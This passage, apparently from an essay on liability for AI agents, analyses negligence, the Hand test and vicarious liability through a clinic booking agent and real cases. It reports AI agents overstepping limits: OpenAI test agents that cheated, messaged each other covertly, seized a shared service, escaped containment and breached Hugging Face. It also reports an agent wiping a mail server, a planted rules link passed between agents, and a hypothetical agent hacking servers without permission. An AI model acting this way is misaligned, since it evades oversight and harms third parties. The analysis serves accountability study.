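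Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham warn of the opposite danger, "agency laundering", in which people hand a task to a technology and then use its involvement to obscure their own responsibility for the result. Air Canada tried something like this after its chatbot gave a traveller, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about a bereavement discount. The airline argued, according to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words, but a tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

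Both errors can occur in the same case. The clinic might tell Ms Smith that "the system" cancelled her appointment and privately reprimand the receptionist for not noticing. The way to avoid both is to ask what each party could have done differently with the knowledge and powers it had. The receptionist could have done very little. The manager could have restricted the agent's access, and neither the receptionist's lapse nor the agent's involvement changes that.

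### Who could have avoided the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested that the law should place losses on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". This would give that party a reason to take precautions and so keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions low.

The clinic could install the hard limit for 5,000 dollars, but other operators will have the same problem, and the cheapest solution depends on how many there are. Suppose the developer could remove 95 per cent of these failures for everyone by spending 2 million dollars on further training. With 100 operators like the clinic, separate hard limits would cost 500,000 dollars altogether, so the operators should install them. With more than 400, the training would be cheaper. The maker of the booking software might be able to solve the problem for less than either by adding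 one switch for all its customers.

The test can also give the uncomfortable answer that the victim is responsible, because sometimes she can easily avoid the harm. Ms Smith could have phoned to check that her appointment was still in the diary. If everyone who wrote about an urgent appointment spent three minutes doing this, it would take 50 hours a month in total, which is worse than paying a programmer once. Patients also can't take a precaution against a risk that nobody has told them about. Even if phoning were less of a burden, it would be strange to conclude that the clinic had treated Ms Smith properly.

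Calabresi's test is more useful for deciding who should pay for future precautions than for deciding who was to blame. Even if the developer should have retrained the model, the clinic still had to decide what to do with the model it had. Similarly, a pedestrian who sees a car running a red light should stay on the pavement, even though the driver should stop.

### A jury's division in Benavides v. Tesla

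Juries sometimes have to quantify each party's share of responsibility. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

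Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame. In a statement quoted by Carscoops, it said that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the victims, 67 per cent. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, jurors decided that Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped to make drivers inattentive.

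The percentages add up to 100 because they divide compensation. Tesla also owed 200 million dollars in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for its own conduct. That was nearly five times the 42.6 million it owed in compensation. The jury imposed this penalty even though it held the driver, McGee, twice as responsible as Tesla for the crash, which would make little sense if blame were a fixed total and McGee's share left little for Tesla.

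In the same case, Tesla argued that the jury should not have heard about Elon Musk's public claims for Autopilot. The judge rejected this argument. Electrek (2026), which approves of the decision, writes that Tesla had used those claims for years to sell the feature. A developer's advertising can therefore count against it even when the customer has behaved badly, so the clinic would be wise to keep the developer's sales emails.

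The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about 128 million dollars. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also wants a reversal, lists the appeal as pending.

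The 67 and 33 per cent split doesn't transfer to the clinic, because McGee took his eyes off the road seconds before the crash, whereas the clinic's mistake was to leave the diary unprotected for months. The more useful lesson is that the jury rejected Tesla's claim that a reckless driver relieved the company of all responsibility.

### The Hugging Face breach and a company in both roles

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had trained the models and was also running them. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and many tried to cheat. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

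OpenAI, as the developer, made some of the decisions that made this possible. It had trained the model that did most of the damage to be highly persistent. During training, models sometimes met tasks they could not complete in the intended way, and received rewards for getting round the obstacle by tampering with their surroundings. OpenAI didn't intend this, but its own review found that the tampering increased over one of the training runs.

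OpenAI made other decisions as the operator. It ran the test without the safeguards it gives customers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at full strength. That is a sensible thing to measure, but the lack of safeguards made containment much more important. The containment had a weak point, a shared software service that all the agents could reach with the same credentials. The test also encouraged cheating. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

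OpenAI also had chances to stop. In late May an internal team saw an agent passing messages through the shared service and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the service crashed, investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

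The restart seems the hardest decision to defend. Before 5 July, OpenAI's staff might have believed the problem was odd but contained. Afterwards, they knew that agents in this kind of test had seized control of a system meant to restrict them, and two days was little time to find every other way the agents could get out.

One result from OpenAI's later experiments suggests that prompts help. When the company repeated the test with the system prompt and surrounding software that its customers get, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than one per cent of its previous level. These figures are preliminary, and they make OpenAI's own products look good. The same reduction in July would have left about seven attackers instead of 700. It isn't clear whether seven could have carried out the attack, since METR found that the agents could not have achieved what they did without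 working together.

When one company is both developer and operator, it has fewer excuses. OpenAI could not say that a supplier had misled it about the model, or that it lacked the power to retrain, restrict or switch off the model. Hugging Face also knew whom to ask for an explanation. The problem of many hands remained, but within the company. One team had seen the messages in May, and others handled the alarms. OpenAI writes that its incident-response leaders did not understand in early July what the communication between agents meant. Poor communication between colleagues is a weak excuse for a company to give, because the company is responsible for organising their work.

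Weaknesses outside OpenAI also help to explain how the agents got in. Some Hugging Face users had left their credentials exposed on the internet, and there were flaws in both Hugging Face's systems and the shared service, which another company had written. These weaknesses don't reduce OpenAI's responsibility, just as an unlocked window doesn't reduce a burglar's. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, who strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. If that is right, it rules out the worst kind of blame, but the lawsuits and official inquiries that follow such incidents will still have to consider whether the company was careless.

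Having one company in both roles also has a disadvantage. A separate operator that suffers from a faulty model has its own reasons to ask the developer awkward questions, but at OpenAI nobody was in that position. OpenAI invited METR to investigate and gave it more than a thousand transcripts, but OpenAI chose the period METR could examine and could remove confidential information. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training. METR stands by its conclusions and states that every important redaction was mentioned. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced its editing. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

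At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Josh Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for the harm that faulty products cause, as other manufacturers do. He cited the breach as the kind of failure that would lead to recalls or lawsuits in other industries, Krishnan reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026). But the breach is a poor example for a rule that covers only developers, because a business that had bought the same models, given them shared credentials and restarted them after a break-in would have borne a great deal of responsibility, even though it had not trained them.

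### Longer chains

Many agents involve more than two parties. Shapira and colleagues gave a group of agents email accounts, storage and unrestricted permission to run commands, then had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. One agent, which had no tool for deleting a single email, deleted its owner's entire mail server to protect someone else's secret at that person's request.

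The paper lists five candidates for blame but doesn't decide among them: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the makers of the software that gave the agent such wide powers, and the company that trained the model. Part of the difficulty comes from looking for a single culprit. The agent can't remedy the harm, but each of the other four could have acted differently, and one party's failure doesn't excuse another's. Unusually, the owner was both the operator and the victim. If the server had held Ms Smith's medical letters, the owner would have owed Ms Smith an explanation and a remedy, regardless of what the owner could then recover from the others.

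In another case, an outsider got an agent to store a link to a set of rules that the outsider could edit. The agent then sent the link to a second agent without being asked. The second agent's owner may never have heard of the outsider and had no control over what the first agent sent, but she could decide whether her own agent accepted instructions from strangers. The study's cases were deliberate attacks on agents with almost no restrictions, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

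In a hypothetical case from IMDA's paper, everybody is fairly careful. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from a company called Y. Every time she gives it a new task, she tells it to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact, and she includes examples. One evening she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The document with her details is unavailable because the cloud company that stores it is carrying out maintenance, so the agent hacks into the company's servers. This prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, which identity thieves then use. The agent noted in its reasoning log that the step required Alice's permission, but that she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

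Alice seems like the operator because she chose the task, but the group preferred to call her the user. Her prompt was more careful than the clinic's. She could have watched the agent all night, but that would have defeated the purpose of having it book the class for her. The group concluded that the harm could have occurred even if everyone in the chain took reasonable care. It did not settle who should bear the loss, but it thought several considerations were relevant, including how clearly each company had disclosed the agent's limitations, who benefited from the agent, and whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent.

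These considerations mostly favour Alice. Y's terms of use make her responsible for everything the agent does, including "unexpected actions", which would turn her into a moral crumple zone. Whether such a term is binding is a legal question, but the moral objection is that it puts the loss on the person least able to prevent it. Y could have confined the agent to websites that Alice had approved, or made it stop when a document was unavailable. Y also earns money from all its customers and can spread the cost of a rare disaster among them.

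Alice should still switch the agent off, hand over its log and tell the cloud company what she had asked it to do. It would be harsh to demand much more from someone who bought a finished product and used it as its maker intended. The clinic's manager can't use this defence, because the clinic decided for itself what its agent could do to the diary.

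## When reasonable precautions defeat a negligence claim

If Ms Smith sues the clinic over her heart appointment, she will probably claim negligence. Safeguards help an operator most against this kind of claim, because a defendant who took reasonable care wins even if its agent plainly caused the harm. Whether the clinic's prompt amounts to reasonable care depends on what other precautions it could have taken and how burdensome they would have been.

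### The elements of negligence

Ms Smith generally has to prove that the clinic owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by failing to take reasonable precautions, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law recognises. Keith (2026) lists the same four elements (duty, breach, causation and damage) in *Panel*, a report on a Washington discussion of rogue AI agents. The details vary between countries and between American states.

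Duty should be easy to prove here, since a clinic owes care to its own patients. Duty is harder to prove when someone else's crime comes between the AI system and the victim. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Victims' families and survivors have brought similar suits. On 25 November, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked a federal court to dismiss the amended versions.

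Safeguards matter mainly in deciding whether the defendant breached its duty of care. The court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonably careful person in its position would have done. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official who spoke at the Washington discussion, expected lawyers to pursue the company and courts to examine its conduct, not the model's. The developer's alignment training therefore helps the clinic only to the extent that it made the clinic's own decisions more sensible.

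A careless operator can still defeat a negligence claim if its carelessness did not cause the harm. Suppose Ms Smith argues that the clinic should have installed the hard limit. She has to show that the limit would probably have saved her appointment. It would have stopped 95 per cent of the agent's failures, but not this one if a receptionist had forgotten to mark her appointment as urgent. In that case, the clinic's carelessness would not have caused her loss, and she would need to find another precaution that it should have taken.

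A negligence claim also depends on the harm done. Courts in many places are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, so Ms Smith has a stronger case if her heart condition got worse than if she only lost a day's wages. Other patients who faced the same risk but kept their appointments have no claim in negligence.

### The Learned Hand test

The American judge Learned Hand suggested a way to decide which precautions a careful person takes. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, he compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is a breach if

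B < P × L

For an agent that handles thousands of messages, P × L becomes the expected harm over a period. At the clinic, this is $12,000 a month, from four failures at $3,000 each. Since few precautions prevent all the harm, it is useful to compare the cost of each further precaution with the harm it would prevent.

Suppose the clinic could take three precautions. Improving the prompt would cost 100 dollars a month in staff time and halve the failures. Adding the hard limit would cost 5,000 dollars for the programmer and 1,000 for testing, which is 2,000 a month if the clinic pays over three months, and almost nothing afterwards. Having staff check every message against the diary before any change takes effect would cost 40,000 dollars a month, at five minutes a message and 24 dollars an hour.

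| Precaution | Monthly cost | Expected harm before it | Expected harm after it | Harm prevented | Does the test require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompt | 100 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Hard limit | 2,000 | 6,000 | 300 | 5,700 | Yes |
| Staff check every message | 40,000 | 300 | 0 at best | 300 at most | No |

On these figures, the clinic breaches its duty if it relies on the prompt alone, even a good one. The better prompt prevents more harm than the limit and costs much less, which is a good reason to write it. But the manager could still have prevented another 5,700 dollars of harm for 2,000 by adding the limit, so the prompt is not a defense to a claim about that harm. The test requires both precautions, whichever the clinic adopts first. If it starts with the limit, the expected harm falls from 12,000 to 600 dollars, and the better prompt then prevents another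 300 at a cost of 100.

The clinic must also consider each precaution separately. If its lawyer presented the hard limit and the staff check as one package costing 42,000 dollars a month, the package would look far too expensive compared with 6,000 dollars of harm. The staff check accounts for nearly all of that cost but adds little benefit beyond what the hard limit provides.

Ms Smith's lawyer may look for a cheaper precaution than any of these, since the clinic cannot prove it did enough just by showing that one further precaution costs too much. For example, the booking software could text patients whenever the agent cancels an appointment and let them restore it with one reply. If this cost 50 dollars a month and saved two thirds of the appointments that the agent would otherwise still lose, it would prevent 200 dollars of harm, and the clinic would have to adopt it under the test.

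The same reasoning applies to the decision to use the agent. In the example, the agent saves the clinic 8,000 dollars a month in wages. With the original prompt and no other safeguard, patients could expect to lose 12,000 dollars a month. A careful clinic would not have used the agent on those terms unless its convenience was worth a good deal to patients or receptionists would have lost many of the same appointments. With the better prompt and the limit, patients' expected losses fall to 300 dollars, and it would make little sense to require the clinic to give up 8,000 dollars to prevent them. Good safeguards can therefore make it reasonable to use a system that would otherwise have been unreasonable to use.

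### Who bears the remaining 300 dollars

If the clinic was careful, the patients bear their own losses. Negligence law shifts a loss to someone else only if that person was at fault, and the clinic was not at fault for refusing to spend 40,000 dollars to prevent 300 dollars of harm.

An average loss of 300 dollars a month means that about once every ten months one patient loses an appointment and, on average, 3,000 dollars. The chance of at least one such loss in a year is about 70 per cent. Ms Smith could be that patient and still lose her case because the clinic did everything a court would require. The clinic would still owe her an explanation and, if the moral argument for repairing harm is right, probably some money. Negligence law would not make the clinic pay, but strict liability, which applies without fault, would.

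The law gives the clinic a financial reason to be careful, provided that patients claim. If it has the better prompt but not the limit, it could owe 5,700 dollars a month for the losses that the limit would have prevented. Once it installs the limit, it owes nothing. But most people would hesitate to sue over 3,000 dollars, and some would never discover why their appointment had disappeared. If only one patient in twenty claimed successfully, the clinic would pay 285 dollars a month and the limit would take 21 months to pay for itself, so a manager who thought only about lawsuits might put it off.

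### What the test leaves uncertain

A trial is much less exact than this calculation, because juries are usually asked what a reasonably careful person would have done, and judges seldom have reliable figures to put into the formula. The formula is more useful for exposing a bad excuse, such as "we couldn't afford the limit", than for determining exactly how much care the law requires.

Some harms are hard to price. The average loss of 3,000 dollars may include both a wasted bus fare and a cancer found four months late, and people disagree about what dollar figure to put on the late diagnosis. It sometimes helps to work out how wrong the average would have to be to change the answer. Once the better prompt is in place, the hard limit prevents 1.9 failures a month, so it passes the test even in its most expensive months as long as the average loss exceeds about 1,050 dollars. Staff checks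 would pass only if the average loss exceeded 400,000 dollars. The clinic can therefore see that it needed the limit without knowing the exact price of a delayed diagnosis. But a hospital whose agent could cancel transplant surgery might well have to pay for the checks.

The failure rate may be just as uncertain. Suppose a manager reasonably believed that the agent failed once in 50,000 messages. With the better prompt, the limit would then prevent only 570 dollars of harm a month. That is less than it costs in each of the first three months, but its total cost is 6,000 dollars, and it would prevent that much harm within 11 months. A one-off cost must be compared with the harm that the precaution prevents over its whole life, because otherwise almost any precaution that needs a programmer would seem too expensive.

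A manager who doesn't know the failure rate can't assume a convenient one, since testing is itself a precaution. The standard is what a careful person would have known when the manager decided, not what people learned afterwards.

The test is least useful for rare disasters. The Washington speakers noted that insurers would struggle to price AI risks because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. If one faulty update made the agents at a hundred clinics fail on the same morning, the losses could be far worse than those from a hundred ordinary failures, because the patients would all compete for the same few replacement appointments.

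Precautions can also impose burdens other than money. If OpenAI had left every safeguard on in its hacking tests, it would not have learned the models' full capabilities. That burden might excuse leaving out those safeguards, but not the shared credentials.

The formula also treats 2,000 dollars of the clinic's money as equal to 2,000 dollars of harm to a patient who never agreed to the risk. Hansson objects that ordinary risk analysis ignores who pays and who suffers, and his objection applies here too. The clinic's omission of the limit fails even this lenient test, so the objection matters more for the remaining 300 dollars.

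### Why common practice is not a full defence

The manager might say that every clinic in the city relies on a prompt. If that is true, it is evidence in her favour, because it suggests that sensible people thought a prompt was enough and that no better precaution was widely known.

Following industry custom doesn't settle whether a defendant took reasonable care, because courts have the final say on what care requires. Hand explained this in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost barges in a storm off the American east coast. They had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, and most other tug owners did not supply radios either. Hand still held the owners liable, because a radio was cheap compared with the loss it could prevent and he thought a whole industry might have been too slow to adopt a useful device.

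This matters for AI agents because customs for using them are so new. Businesses have had little time to learn which safeguards work, and many may have copied one another's prompts without testing them. If two hundred clinics all leave their diaries open to the same mistake, a court learns little about whether that was reasonable.

In a closely related area, complaints about a doctor's treatment, courts have traditionally given much more weight to what other doctors do than they give to custom elsewhere. The clinic might try to claim the same deference, but it would be a poor fit for software that moves appointments, since deciding who may delete a record takes no medical training.

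Falling below common practice can also count against an operator. If most clinics had already installed a hard limit, Ms Smith's lawyer could use that to show the limit was available and affordable. The clinic would then have to explain what made its diary different.

### How public incidents change what is foreseeable

A defendant usually isn't negligent for failing to prevent a harm that no careful person would have anticipated. As in the moral argument about the unfenced pond, courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact chain of events. Each well-publicised incident makes it harder for later defendants to argue that the same kind of harm was unforeseeable.

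There were many such incidents in 2026. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), written for four nonprofits suing five AI companies, alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by an American law firm, adds an attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website. Dickinson Wright expects claimants who can't prove intent to argue that a company deployed, without reasonable safeguards, something it knew or should have known was risky.

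An incident helps show what a defendant should have foreseen only from the time a careful defendant would have heard of it. The attack on RubyGems happened in May, two months before the breach of Hugging Face, but independent researchers linked it to OpenAI's agents only later. It therefore does little to show what OpenAI should have expected in July, unless the company's own records revealed the link sooner. The warnings its staff received in May, June and early July are much better evidence.

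An earlier incident also has to resemble the harm to show that the harm was foreseeable. A business that gives an agent broad internet access in late 2026 would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it to break into another company's computers. News of such break-ins gives much less reason to expect that a booking agent will misread "forget it". For the clinic, the four cancellations in its first month's log matter more than any news report.

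### Warnings and error reduction in *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for the company without a full trial, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and had worked to reduce errors.

The case supports the view that a known possibility of error does not by itself prove negligence. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, released it anyway, and won. This fits the Hand test, which measures negligence by what more the defendant should have done, not by whether its product was perfect.

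A warning would help the clinic less than it helped OpenAI in *Walters*. A journalist who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes can check a claim before he publishes it, but Ms Smith can't check a cancellation before the agent makes it, and a notice on the clinic's website wouldn't restore her appointment. The warning in *Walters* also mattered because, in defamation law specifically, a warning affects whether a reasonable reader would take the words as fact. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that deletes a record, because the deletion takes effect whatever a reader believes.

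The clinic also can't rely only on the developer's efforts. OpenAI was defending its own work on its own model. An operator has to show that it took reasonable care in its own decisions, including those about permissions.

### The LASST suit

The best-known suit over the Hugging Face breach relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, not negligence. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed it against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, alleging that the company broke the state's anti-hacking law. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access and does not ask for damages.

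The anti-hacking law concerns access that someone gains or causes "knowingly", so LASST has to prove more than carelessness about what the agents might do. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). If OpenAI's staff sincerely believed that their containment was working, they lacked knowledge, even if the belief was careless. LASST therefore relies heavily on what they had already seen. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes LASST's allegation that OpenAI ran the tests "without the production classifiers intended to prevent models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity". LASST also points to the company's decision to restart the tests on 7 July.

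In a negligence claim, the more natural question about that restart is whether a two-day pause was enough. Waiting another week would have delayed some research, but the Hand test would probably have required it after what the staff had just seen. Nobody has published figures, however, for the burden of waiting or the expected harm. The speakers in Washington raised similar doubts about whether OpenAI had isolated the agents properly, monitored them and acted quickly enough.

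Hugging Face would be the obvious company to bring a negligence claim, but it has not joined LASST's suit. LASST had to show an injury of its own, so it says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the breach. That injury is very different from the broken servers and stolen credentials that a court would expect in a negligence case.

LASST also accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", and mentions a letter in which OpenAI and others urged organisations to put more into cyber defence. The accusation is relevant to negligence because L in Hand's formula includes the losses of strangers, so a company that counts only its own losses will take fewer precautions than it should.

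### The Florida suit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the breach. The claims include gross negligence, public nuisance, strict liability and deceptive marketing (Top Class Actions, 2026). Gross negligence usually means disregarding an obvious and serious danger, so it is harder to prove than ordinary negligence. The original suit is mainly about ChatGPT's effects on children and its alleged role in the Florida State University shooting.

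On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. He now also relied on the escaped agents. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), he argues that the state needs to show only that it is substantially likely to win, without separately proving irreparable harm, because a consumer-protection statute expressly allows such orders. If the court agrees, it could grant the injunction without deciding whether OpenAI was negligent.

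Uthmeier also uses OpenAI's warnings against it. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes his claim that the company admits to providing "a service without fully knowing how it works". Such statements are good evidence that OpenAI could foresee trouble, but weaker evidence that it took too little care, since a surgeon can use an anaesthetic carefully without fully knowing how it works.

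### The precautions OpenAI cites

OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit". According to Dickinson Wright, the company responded to the suit by citing its published technical report, its slower development and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reports that OpenAI replied in Florida that it had paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when confident of additional safeguards.

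OpenAI took all of these steps after the breach, so they can't show that it was careful in July. Similarly, a clinic couldn't defend an earlier cancellation by installing the limit the following week. American courts also generally don't let claimants use later repairs as proof of earlier carelessness, partly so that defendants aren't afraid to make them. In a claim for damages, OpenAI would do better to describe the precautions it took before the breach, such as running the tests in an environment meant to be isolated, monitoring them, and blocking the escape routes it had found.

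The later steps are more relevant to an injunction, because the court has to consider what is likely to happen next. If the new safeguards work, the court has less reason to order OpenAI to do anything. LASST argues, however, that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again unless the court intervenes.

Neither court appears to have ruled on these arguments. A federal judge had sent the Florida suit back to state court by mid-September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), and Dickinson Wright still described both suits as unresolved on 9 November.

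Eight attorneys general from other states announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, find that many of the accusations resemble earlier ones against Meta. California's suit, filed on 16 November, deals more directly with the breach. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Bonta, the state's attorney general, calls the attack "predictable" and one of at least 80 incidents. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of either ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. If a careful company would have noticed those signs, it would make little difference to a negligence claim whether OpenAI ignored or missed them.

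OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab". That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it would be a risky defence to negligence. The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* were held liable for not supplying radios even though most other carriers didn't supply them either. And if every major lab has identified the danger, OpenAI could foresee it.

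## When the operator is liable however careful it was

If the clinic has written a good prompt, installed the hard limit and tested the agent, Ms Smith will probably lose a negligence claim. She would do better under a rule that makes the clinic liable however careful it was. Courts have long applied such a rule to employers, even those who had told their staff not to do what caused the harm. Those cases are the closest legal precedent for deciding how a prompt affects the clinic's liability.

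### Employers who had forbidden the act

The London General Omnibus Company gave its drivers a card saying they "must not on any account race with or obstruct another omnibus". One of them drove across the path of a rival's omnibus anyway and caused an accident. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the judge told the jury that the company was liable if the driver had acted for his employer's purposes, but not if he had acted for his own. The jury found against the company, and the appeal judges held that it had to pay despite the card.

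This is *vicarious liability*, which makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. The employee must have done something wrong, usually by being careless, but the employer need not have. The omnibus company was liable even though its prohibition was very clear.

The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to a crime in *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972). Hotels in Portland, Oregon, had broken antitrust law by agreeing to buy less from suppliers who refused to help pay for attracting conventions to the city. The manager of one hotel and his assistant testified that they had twice told their purchasing agent not to take part. The agent admitted threatening a supplier anyway, out of personal anger. The court upheld the conviction of Western International Hotels, which ran the hotel.

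Some of the judges' reasons also apply to AI. They observed that owners press their staff for profits, that staff under this pressure are unlikely to take seriously a general direction to obey the law, and that the company keeps the profits if staff break the law. An operator who tells a sales agent to maximise revenue and adds "always act lawfully" relies on the same kind of general direction.

The judges added that a company can't clear itself by issuing instructions without enforcing them by "means commensurate with the obvious risks". They did not say that a well-enforced instruction would be a defence. Their general rule makes a company liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs, even against express instructions. The court based this rule on the purposes of the antitrust statute, so it doesn't automatically extend to other crimes. Still, the remark suggests how a judge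 might view a clinic that told its agent "never cancel an urgent appointment" but left it able to cancel one.

### Acts outside the job

Employers don't have to pay for all the harm their employees cause at work. In *Limpus*, one of the judges gave the example of a footman who decides to drive his master's coach. The footman may believe he is helping, but driving isn't part of his job, so the master isn't liable for any damage he causes.

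The Court of Appeal decided a similar case in *Iqbal v London Transport Executive* (1973). A bus couldn't leave its garage because another bus was in the way. The driver, Mohammad Iqbal, asked his conductor to fetch an engineer to move the other bus. The conductor had never driven a bus and knew that London Transport forbade him to, but he tried to move it himself and trapped Iqbal between the two vehicles. The court held that London Transport was not liable.

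The judges asked whether the prohibition limited what the conductor's job was, or only how he should do it. They decided that it limited the job, because a conductor's work was to collect fares and look after passengers. Two years later, the same court considered a milkman who had broken his employer's rules by letting a child help on his round, where the child was injured. It held the employer liable because the milkman was still delivering milk, though in a forbidden way.

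The clinic's prompt is much more like the milkman's orders than the conductor's. The agent's job is to move appointments, and cancelling the wrong one is doing that job badly. The clinic couldn't escape liability by rewording the prompt to say that urgent appointments are "outside your role", since the judges in *Iqbal* also considered what the conductor's duties would have been without the prohibition. The clinic would have a better argument if the agent did something unrelated to appointments, such as ordering medicines through an account that a receptionist had left open.

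OpenAI's agents are a harder case. OpenAI could argue that their job was to attack targets inside a test, not to break into Hugging Face. But the job was hacking, and they apparently broke in to do better in the test, so they seem more like a driver racing a rival omnibus than a conductor driving a bus.

### Whether software can take an employee's place

In all these cases, a person had done something wrong. American law has traditionally treated software differently from people. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that judges often follow, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, the booking agent is legally a tool, like a telephone. An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, adds that under the Restatement an agent must consent to act for someone else, and that courts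 probably won't treat an AI system as a legal person.

Treating the agent as an instrument prevents the clinic from blaming it, but can also help the clinic avoid liability. Suppose a receptionist carelessly cancels Ms Smith's appointment. The clinic has to pay for any legally recognised harm, however well it chose and trained her, because she did wrong in the course of her work. If the agent makes the same mistake, no one at the clinic has legally done wrong unless a person there was careless. A careful clinic could therefore stop paying for this kind of mistake by replacing the receptionist with software.

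In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) objects to this incentive. He asks why businesses would hire human writers, lawyers or doctors if AI were cheaper and using it also excused them from liability for its mistakes. He argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A court that accepted this could ask whether a person who did what the agent did would have been careless. This test works well when the agent misreads "forget it", because a sensible receptionist would have checked what the patient meant, but it works less well for mistakes that no person would make.

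Other rules of agency law might count against the clinic even though its prompt forbade the cancellation. Mondaq explains that an agent has "apparent authority" if the business's own conduct gives outsiders good reason to believe that the agent may act for it. Ms Smith has never seen the prompt, and the clinic told her to arrange appointments through the agent. A business can also approve an act afterwards by knowingly accepting its benefits. If the manager finds the forbidden cancellation in the log and gives the slot to another paying patient, the clinic will struggle to argue that it never authorised the cancellation. These rules help show that the cancellation was the clinic's own act, but Ms Smith would still need a legal ground for compensation.

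### When a chatbot's words count as the company's own

Courts can treat software's output as the company's own statement, which avoids the question of whether software is like an employee. Lawyers often cite the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) for this, although the decision is narrower than its reputation suggests.

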